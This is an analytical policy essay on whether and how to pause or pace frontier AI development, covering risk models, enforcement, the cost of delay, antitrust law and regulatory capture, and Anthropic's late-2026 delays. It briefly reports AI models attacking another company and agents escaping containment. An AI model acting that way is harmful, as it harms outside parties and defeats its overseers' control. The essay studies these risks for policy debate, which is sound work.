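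Grace also built a simple model in which a careful developer does best by giving up the lead. In her example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. A careful developer that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first, compared with 50% if it ignores safety. But half of its safety work also makes the rival's AI safer, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and the result depends on the rival using the research. Still, the model shows that falling behind a careless developer isn't always worse than racing it.

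### Domestic rules that raise the worldwide risk

Some rules that make the leader's own AI safer still increase the danger to the world. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan compares rules for a leader whose follower is six months behind and keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and a lag on research models lowers it to 68%. When Gan takes the follower into account, both rules are worse for the world than no rule.

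| Rule for the leader | Worldwide risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | Worldwide risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute serves customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Compute floors, leaving 5% for capability research | 41% | 31% | 86% |
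| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous. Meanwhile, the follower keeps learning from the leader and almost catches up. Two countries then have very dangerous models for longer, and one of them has done much less safety research. The leader stays ahead under both rules, so keeping the lead isn't enough to make a slowdown safe.

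Compute floors do better because they slow the leader throughout and reserve a quarter of its compute for safety research. The one-year pause helps most if the leader uses the year to work on safety, and much less if it only uses its chips to serve customers.

These results count against some kinds of pacing as well as some pauses. Gan does not model Amodei's milder lag of 60 to 90 days, which would presumably have a smaller effect. But a government that judged such a rule only by its own companies' safety could make the world more dangerous without noticing.

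### Why one assumption changes 7% to 79%

In the main version of Gan's model, the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes the takeoff period. In the alternative, the other country continues until it finishes too. The ceiling and the lag then no longer make matters worse, because one country finishing quickly no longer protects anyone from the other. But the risk is at least 86% under every rule in the table.

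The value of a long joint pause depends on the same assumption. When both countries pause for 24 months while continuing safety research, the risk of catastrophe is 7% if the first to finish ends the danger and 79% if it doesn't.

The gap comes from the follower's slower safety research. By Gan's formulas, a leader that moves its capability compute into safety research for two years makes a model of any given capability about 99% less dangerous, while the follower makes its own models only about 64% less dangerous. After the pause, the leader finishes first and fairly safely. If that ends the danger, the follower never reaches the capability levels where its weaker safety research would matter most. If it doesn't, the follower passes through those levels with too little protection, and nearly all of the 79% comes from that stage.

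Gan suggests a "defensive intervention" as one way the first country might end the danger, and acknowledges that this is an assumption. A country with superhuman AI might give its rival better safety methods or disable the rival's data centres. If China expected its data centres to be disabled, it would have little reason to join a pause that left the United States in front. The 7% may therefore depend on an outcome that the trailing country would refuse to accept in advance.

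Sharing safety research would reduce the danger without an attack. If the leader pauses for one year and both countries finish, the risk is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The same effect makes restraint worthwhile in Grace's example.

The risk also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 24-month joint pause would leave a risk of 26% instead of 7%, even if the first country to finish ended the danger.

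### Lost learning

Belrose thinks alignment research needs continued access to stronger models. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose believed developers could already align pretty well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general system to study and worked mainly on theory, much of which Belrose considers useless or misleading. Some methods that worked, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, also made the models more useful. A ban on capability research might therefore also stop some safety research.

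This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now because, as Amodei says, researchers already have models worth studying. The years before GPT-3 are also a poor comparison, because researchers in a pause would still have the best existing models.

Bostrom is more concerned with when a pause happens. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after artificial general intelligence exists but before its wide release, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow. In his models, the best policy is therefore often to pause for some months or a few years before release, and sometimes to develop faster before reaching that stage. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause when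 it would help.

Governments could easily miss the chance for a late pause. On Gan's full-speed path, half of the rise in capability happens in the last three of the 18 months, so governments that spent three months negotiating could act too late. Slowing down late can also be dangerous if a follower is racing, as the results for the risk ceiling showed. Gan can't say whether the extra learning would make up for this, because the model assumes that safety research is equally productive on weak and strong models.

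This argument barely touches pacing, which gives researchers new models and more time with each of them.

### Enforcement

Belrose opposes even an effective worldwide pause, because the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom also fears that a strong control apparatus would make the world more totalitarian. Enforcement between states could turn violent. Belrose quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of a global ban, who wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

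How intrusive enforcement has to be depends largely on how long the ban lasts. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 10,000 of today's chips for a month, chips improve at the rate Belrose gives, and better methods halve the compute required each year. After two years, the same run needs about 1,400 new chips, which inspectors could still look for in data centres. After ten years, it needs less than one. Officials would then have to search ordinary offices and homes, or stop people from discovering better methods. The limits on research in the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would slow this progress, but enforcing them would mean policing what scientists study.

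Governments can already use their power over AI arbitrarily. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Clear legal limits on what officials may block might reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions, but a vague emergency power to pause AI could increase it.

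A race can concentrate power too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could put itself above all others. Anyone who fears tyranny should compare the risk from inspectors with the risk from a government or company that wins the race.

Critics also can't simply add the danger of tyranny to the danger of less careful developers. A stricter ban requires more control but lets less work move elsewhere, so no single ban is likely to have the worst of both problems. Bostrom treats the two dangers as alternatives, and Belrose says the two objections apply to different cases.

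A company that slows down unilaterally needs no enforcement. A law that paced development would put inspectors inside a few companies, which would intrude on them but wouldn't require watching everyone else.

### A ban that never ends, or ends at a bad moment

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides past moratoriums on technology into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. In the first group he puts the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the three-year American pause, begun in 2014, on research that could make viruses more dangerous. He thinks an indefinite AI pause is somewhat plausible, and that campaigners could make it more likely by demanding a pause without saying what kind.

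A pause could go on without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Bostrom compares officials who delay ending a pause to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Leaders will also usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may have personal reasons to wait. Competition would normally end such delays, so he worries more about a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion.

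People who warn against a pause often cite American nuclear power. In *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevented major accidents after 1975 by preventing any new plants until 2023. Both claims are exaggerated. Dozens of reactors ordered earlier started up after 1975, and one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. But no company got permission to start building a new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Regulation, high costs and weak demand all contributed.

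Grace finds the fear that AI research would never restart "wild" and expects any delay to be finite. But one of her own examples of restraint lasted about three decades. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year.

Governments could also lift a ban too early. Belrose expects that progress in other countries will set a deadline for lifting it, and that the decision will become a culture war that has little to do with the state of safety research. One answer is to plan the end of a pause in advance. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

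A pause with a fixed end date is less likely to continue indefinitely, but safety research may not be ready by then. The October 2025 statement calls for a ban that would be lifted only after broad scientific consensus, which determined doubters could block for decades. Governments could combine the two approaches by letting a ban expire unless they voted to renew it, though they could still end it early.

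A speed limit could outlast its purpose as well. The loss would be smaller, because AI would still reach the same capabilities eventually.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die in the meantime.

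In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it doesn't kill them. Someone who wanted only to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today would then rather launch it immediately than never, unless the risk of it killing everyone was above 97%.

Waiting changes the calculation because safety research can reduce the risk. In the next version of the model, the best delay in years is

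t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of killing everyone at the start, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly risk of dying from other causes is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the fraction in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The formula gives these delays:

| Fall in risk each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk |
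|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months |

Delays are longest when safety research is moderately productive, because very productive research soon does its job and research that achieves almost nothing leaves little to wait for.

The short delays depend heavily on what Bostrom counts. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under the formula, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. That risk is acceptable in the model only because the model leaves out everyone who might be born later. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider other factors too. In 2003, he showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for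 someone who counts future generations, if the delays make extinction less likely.

The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant risk of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75% of the world's population. Using that death rate lengthens the eight-month delay in the table to roughly a decade. The delay grows by about as much if superintelligence would add 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360. Bostrom's more detailed models include other factors, some of which favour waiting longer and some launching sooner.

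In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who leaves room for a pause near the end. But Häggström, who is 58, also worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. His worry shows that concern for people alive today doesn't by itself favour speed, since they would also die in a catastrophe.

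Delay would hurt some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, ill or poor people have the most to gain from early superintelligence and the least to lose, so giving them priority shortens the best delay. Grace hopes that narrower AI could provide much of the medical benefit in the meantime, and the draft treaty would still let people use today's safe AI. But neither would help someone whose illness only a much more capable system could cure.

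Pacing would also delay any lives superintelligence might save, and the number of resulting deaths would grow with the length of the delay. Even if superintelligence would have ended all deaths at once, a one-year delay would mean 62 million deaths. In expectation, that delay would still save more people alive today than it would lose if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's scenarios, a well-used year reduces that chance by far more, but nobody has measured how much a year of safety research would actually reduce it.

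## Would pacing entrench the companies that ask for it?

Pacing could also reduce competition. The companies that want it already lead the market, and a rule that slows everyone might protect them from rivals that would otherwise overtake them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an exemption from antitrust (competition) law at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion, but his agency helps enforce that law. The regulations could keep newcomers out, and the exemption could let the leaders collude.

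### How regulation can come to serve an industry

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture. Stigler thought that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many people had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, even if they do it badly. A government can give firms subsidies, barriers against newcomers, limits on substitute products and legal price-fixing, which they can't easily get alone. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, and butter producers would like to suppress margarine. In return, an organised industry can offer politicians votes and money. Its customers may lose more in total, but each loses too little to make fighting back worthwhile.

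Pacing could entrench the companies that ask for it even if nobody is corrupt. Officials who regulate frontier AI need advice from people who understand it, and many of those people work for the companies.

A pacing rule could create similar barriers. The crudest rule would limit how much each company may improve on its own last model. If every company may gain ten points a year on some capability scale, a newcomer that starts 30 points behind can't catch up, however good its ideas are, as long as the leaders use their full allowance.

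Fixed costs also favour large companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, makes this argument about the voluntary accord six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord calls for monitoring, an internal verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and suggests that such measures might later become law. AI Central argues that the frontier companies already have all of these, while medium-sized rivals and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch.

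Established companies may also help write the tests. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps decide when a model is safe enough also influences when its competitors can release theirs.

Open-weight models are a cheaper substitute for closed models, and established companies would rather not compete with them. A rule can hurt open-weight models without mentioning them. For example, if developers must be able to withdraw a model when inspectors find a fault, they can't release its weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a good reason to test open-weight models more strictly before release, but it also suits companies that sell access to closed models.

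Restricting them could also make defence harder. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the July attack because Claude's safeguards blocked that kind of work.

However, leaving open-weight models alone would not be enough to keep the market competitive. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other competition. For instance, someone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it, and may have to rent them from a company that sells a rival model. An unregulated market can entrench companies too. The paper also argues that the present market may be holding back businesses that build on AI, and that regulation can help them innovate.

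### Why US law distrusts an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains what this means for AI companies that want to cooperate.

A court would first look for an agreement. A company that decides on its own to slow down, even under public pressure, has made no agreement with its rivals, so Section 1 is unlikely to apply. Sacks was right that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs permission to slow down alone.

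If there is an agreement, its legality depends partly on its type. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output *per se*, without considering any justification, because such agreements are almost always harmful. Companies that promise each other not to develop or release stronger models are, at least in form, limiting output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that enforcers could treat such a promise as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation.

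A court might still apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so for college sport in 1984, because teams can't offer a contest unless they agree on some rules. AI companies would find it harder to make that argument, since they already sell their models without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead doubts courts would accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. He thinks courts might be more lenient towards AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction, but few company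 lawyers would want to test this.

The risk also depends on how the companies organise a pause. Felstead applies the law to Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing, in which a failed safety test at one developer leads others to stop related work.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement | High | It looks like a pact to limit output |
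| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor | Uncertain | One company's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead notes that they would also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. Without a law that permits the pause, these features would therefore make the companies easier to prosecute.

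Much other safety work is probably lawful already. Felstead expects most cooperation on testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety testing to survive antitrust law's rule of reason. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Such projects become legally riskier if the companies also exchange release dates or pricing plans, which could help them coordinate commercially.

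### What would an exemption change?

Congress could extend a law that already protects joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government can also limit any damages they owe to the actual harm, instead of the usual triple. But the law doesn't protect agreements that restrict what the participants sell. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

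Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that would help prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. Felstead likes this proposal, but sharing a warning is very different from agreeing to stop work.

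Official guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. Restoring the old guidelines would not help much. Under them, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. The leading AI companies would probably fail both tests. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, but neither the department's answer nor general guidance would stop a customer or a state from suing.

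Informal approval from the White House would not protect an AI pact from antitrust law. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for a scheme to raise petrol prices, although the companies argued that federal officials had known about it and encouraged it. Those officials had no power to exempt them. An AI pact would also need an exemption with proper legal authority.

A law that set the pace would avoid most of these problems. It would also let the government decide how slow development should be, whereas an exemption would let competitors decide that among themselves.

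### Do the companies need one?

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The best argument for a waiver is that fear of a lawsuit can prevent cooperation that a court would eventually allow. Felstead writes that a company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow Washington's policy. According to an article in Lawfare, this fear is dangerous in an industry where competition already encourages companies to cut corners on safety.

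OpenAI is less worried. Altman wrote in September that companies could start without an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, later said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They want a temporary structure for safety talks until Washington has what they regard as real leadership. Several officials have also questioned the need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, also thought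 existing law could allow such work, and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both men.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another objected that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety.

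Some of this disagreement arises because people mean different kinds of cooperation. Lehane and Kanter mean safety work, and they are probably right that companies can do most of it now. But Amodei's plan also includes a common limit on how fast AI may advance. In a 2014 statement, the agencies reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that this doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. "Ruse" may be a fair description when a company blames antitrust law for its failure to share incident reports, but the law is a real obstacle if the company wants to agree with its main rival to limit the pace of development.

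The companies seem to want more than conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had tried earlier in the year to put a much narrower exemption into the annual defence bill. A proposal by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff covers information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy American models, but it would not legalise agreements between companies to limit the pace of development.

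In the meantime, Mondaq advises companies to define each project narrowly, keep commercial plans out of the discussion, continue to make their own decisions, and consider whether they are shutting others out. Talks on those terms could produce common tests and a shared record of accidents, but each company would still have to decide for itself how fast to develop AI.

### Is it a cartel?

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create an AI cartel. Each company spends heavily on training because its rivals do. If all of them slowed down together, they could save much of that money without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. This reasoning is sound but limited, and it fits Gan's model of competing labs.

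The article's facts are less reliable. It describes the companies as "not exactly profitable", but Karpf noted in September that Anthropic had just reached two profitable quarters. The description fits OpenAI, which had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So the wish to save money would explain Altman's support better than it would explain Amodei's proposal.

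The American Conservative also suspects METR because its funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Those ties are real, but they are not payments from Anthropic to METR. The article does allege that Anthropic made a direct payment of $1 billion over five years to a different evaluator, Accenture. If correct, that would be a better reason for concern than the marriage.

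Anthropic's June framework would exempt any developer with little revenue and a small research budget. The claim that regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle" does not account for this exemption. A cartel would normally want the rules to cover its small rivals, because exempt rivals could undercut it.

The article accurately quotes Amodei's request for a waiver, but treats "safety conversations" as another name for cartelisation. It compares his plan with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which American industries wrote codes that often restricted prices and production. Amodei has not proposed limiting prices. Pacing might not reduce sales either, because companies could move chips from research to serving customers and so have more capacity to sell. Customers would, however, wait longer for better models, and antitrust law also protects competition in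 innovation.

The railway comparison is more persuasive. When American railways had to publish their rates, none could secretly undercut the others, which helped keep prices high. Outside evaluators could similarly expose an AI company that broke a pact to slow down. But an agreement that protects the public also needs a way to detect cheating. A better sign of a cartel would be a limit that outlasted the safety problem behind it, or that applied to rivals whose models posed no comparable danger.

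### The regulator that rival companies stopped

In August 2026 the Trump administration was circulating a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering developers of state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order was never issued, and *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, explains who objected.

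Demis Hassabis had been promoting the idea of an industry-funded body to White House officials. It would set standards and try to prevent harm, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority oversees American brokerage firms. Many executives supported it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk worried about who would sit on it and that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In separate conversations, they told Trump that they preferred his light-touch approach, and he did not set the body up.

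Their objection was reasonable, because three companies that dominated the body could write standards to suit their own products. But the objectors had interests too. Meta and Musk's company compete with the three leaders, and Nvidia might sell fewer chips in a slower race. They could have asked for a board with a majority of independent members, which would have dealt with the danger they described. Instead there was no regulator. Firms powerful enough to obtain rules may also be able to block them, and the public may lose in either case.

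The same executives soon came to support restraint themselves. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay a few weeks later. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg helped shape the voluntary accord the companies signed at the end of September. An executive may be happy to endorse restraint in general but less happy with a regulator that rivals might control.

Sacks also has a possible conflict of interest. His venture firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. In May, he persuaded Trump to scrap an order for longer government review of AI models, though Trump later signed a weaker version. The Hindustan Times reports that some officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit by blocking regulation. His warnings about regulatory capture could still be right, as could Amodei's warnings about AI despite Anthropic's interests.

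The American Conservative compares the calls for pacing to an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists. In the standard example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers. The bootleggers' profit is a good reason to examine the details of the ban, but it doesn't show whether people would be better off with less alcohol.

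### Has the government been captured?

Anthropic's current relations with the government do not resemble regulatory capture. A column in The New Indian Express notes that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, and argues that firms don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. Ferguson's remarks support the same conclusion. AI Central reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over their disclosures and their failures to contain AI agents.

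This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't control the present administration, but weaker evidence about the future. A rule can outlast the quarrel, and a hostile agency may become friendlier as its staff and political leaders change. A company could also be on bad terms with the Pentagon and still have friends in Congress or in a new AI agency. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, has the more immediate worry that a few "commercially aligned companies" will write the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver.

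### A rule that entrenches, and one that doesn't

The New Indian Express argues that requiring a certificate for models above a certain capability would lock in companies' ranking as of the day the rule took effect. Whether it would depends on the rule's details.

Suppose a rule requires any company with a model at the specified level to pass a six-month safety assessment before building a stronger one. Company A has just reached that level when the rule takes effect. Company B will reach it four months later.

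| Version of the rule | When A can continue | When B can continue | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Existing models are exempt | Month 0 | Month 10 | 10 months |
| Both companies wait six months | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Both wait, but B needs only three months because A has published its safety methods | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month |

Exempting existing models makes A's lead two and a half times as long. It is also the least safe of the three rules, because the most capable model is not assessed. If both companies wait equally long, A's lead stays the same, and B can still overtake A later with better ideas. If A has to publish its safety methods, the rule holds back A more than B.

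How companies pay for assessments also matters. A $100 million assessment would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% from one that earns $500 million. A levy of 0.4% of revenue would raise about the same total, but the large company would pay $200 million and the small one $2 million. A public body could then choose the assessors and set the tests, so that neither company had power over the other's certificate.

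Treating newcomers fairly can make the race closer. If B is only a month behind, A could lose first place after a short delay, so A has more reason to cut corners wherever the rule allows it. B might also be the less careful company, which is a reason to make it pass the same tests but not to give A a permanent advantage.

Amodei's proposed waiting period raises a similar question, because it would apply only to "much more capable" models and its effect would depend on what they were compared with. If officials compared a new model with the company's own previous one, a company behind the frontier would have to wait even when it was only catching up with models its rivals already used. If they compared it with the best model already in use anywhere, companies that were behind could catch up without waiting, and the wait would fall on those at the frontier, including Anthropic.

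## Have companies and governments acted on the calls?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had postponed training a model without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI had halted some training for about two weeks after its models attacked another company. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had announced nothing that would slow them down. President Trump had persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary promise about safety controls. Three states had passed laws on frontier AI, but no American law limited how fast anyone could develop it.

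### The commitment Anthropic dropped

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy still provides for delays, but only as far as Anthropic's lead over its rivals allows.

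Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if its rivals didn't about seven months before Amodei called for slower development. This favours the critics' reading, because a company bound by such a promise can't easily blame its rivals for its speed. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. But that offer helps only if rivals know who has to join and how anyone would check, and the industry still had no agreed way of checking.

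### What Anthropic has held back since September

Anthropic kept releasing new Claude models after Amodei's September essay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Punto Informatico pointed out the contrast with the essay and added that Anthropic's competitors had done the same.

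Releases are weak evidence about pacing, however, because a company can withhold a finished model without slowing its research, or release one after slowing work on the next. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is better evidence that the company had not slowed down by October.

The first clear delay came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. The company would use the delay of at least six weeks to align its models better and make their weights harder to steal. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead over Anthropic's closest rival.

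Anthropic's real loss is probably smaller. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that Anthropic was continuing smaller experiments, which would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". In Gan's model of three competing labs, a lab that waited and ended up six weeks behind two equal rivals would have about a 31% chance of winning the prize, down from 33%. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though they may have risen for other reasons.

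Anthropic has also moved technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already transferred dozens and is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. This second group is less than 2% of the roughly 5,600 staff implied by Trask's count in July. But they come mainly from the teams that make models more capable, so the transfer slows capability work as well as adding to safety work. If Anthropic only wanted to look responsible, it could have hired new safety staff and left those teams alone.

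Some of the other measures would suit Anthropic even if it cared only about its lead. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These steps make catastrophic misuse less likely and also protect trade secrets from competitors.

The company has also postponed the general release of some finished advanced models because they didn't meet its standards for such capable systems, and it limited one model's internal use while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The internal limit matters more for pacing, since a model speeds up research only if researchers can use it.

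Anthropic has delayed some model releases by choice and others because of government action. In May, Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) noted that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful to release to the public. The Commerce Department then used an export law to hold back Mythos and Fable models for a time, which Representative Ted Lieu called an awkward way to do it, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). By November, a later version of Mythos was on public sale.

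Anthropic's limits are also not all easy to check. It will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't said what progress would satisfy it. Its commitment to wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones is more definite, and METR's embedded evaluators could presumably tell whether Anthropic keeps to it. Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait at least four times as long. Anthropic may be willing to do more once its rivals must do the same, or it may prefer to postpone the more burdensome requirement.

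### The share sale and the critics

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. In a leaked prospectus, the company had set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Karpf had treated the plan to go public as proof that Amodei's worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and predicted that Amodei's proposals would be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". The sale does little to settle whether commercial ambition comes first, because Amodei would want money for compute whether he thought a careful company must stay at the front or simply wanted to win. The warning in the prospectus doesn't settle it either, because a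 company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose every risk it can think of.

Karpf's prediction about revisions is more useful because people can check it against events. The February decision fits the prediction, but the autumn changes don't, since by the end of November Anthropic had let in outside evaluators and accepted a delay it had not promised in September. Karpf compares Anthropic's arrangement with its evaluators to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

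Anthropic promised METR that it could publish its findings without editorial control, according to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026). METR has since criticised the company in public, though Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking much of the evidence. Gyges's point that companies can revoke such access still holds until a law requires them to provide it.

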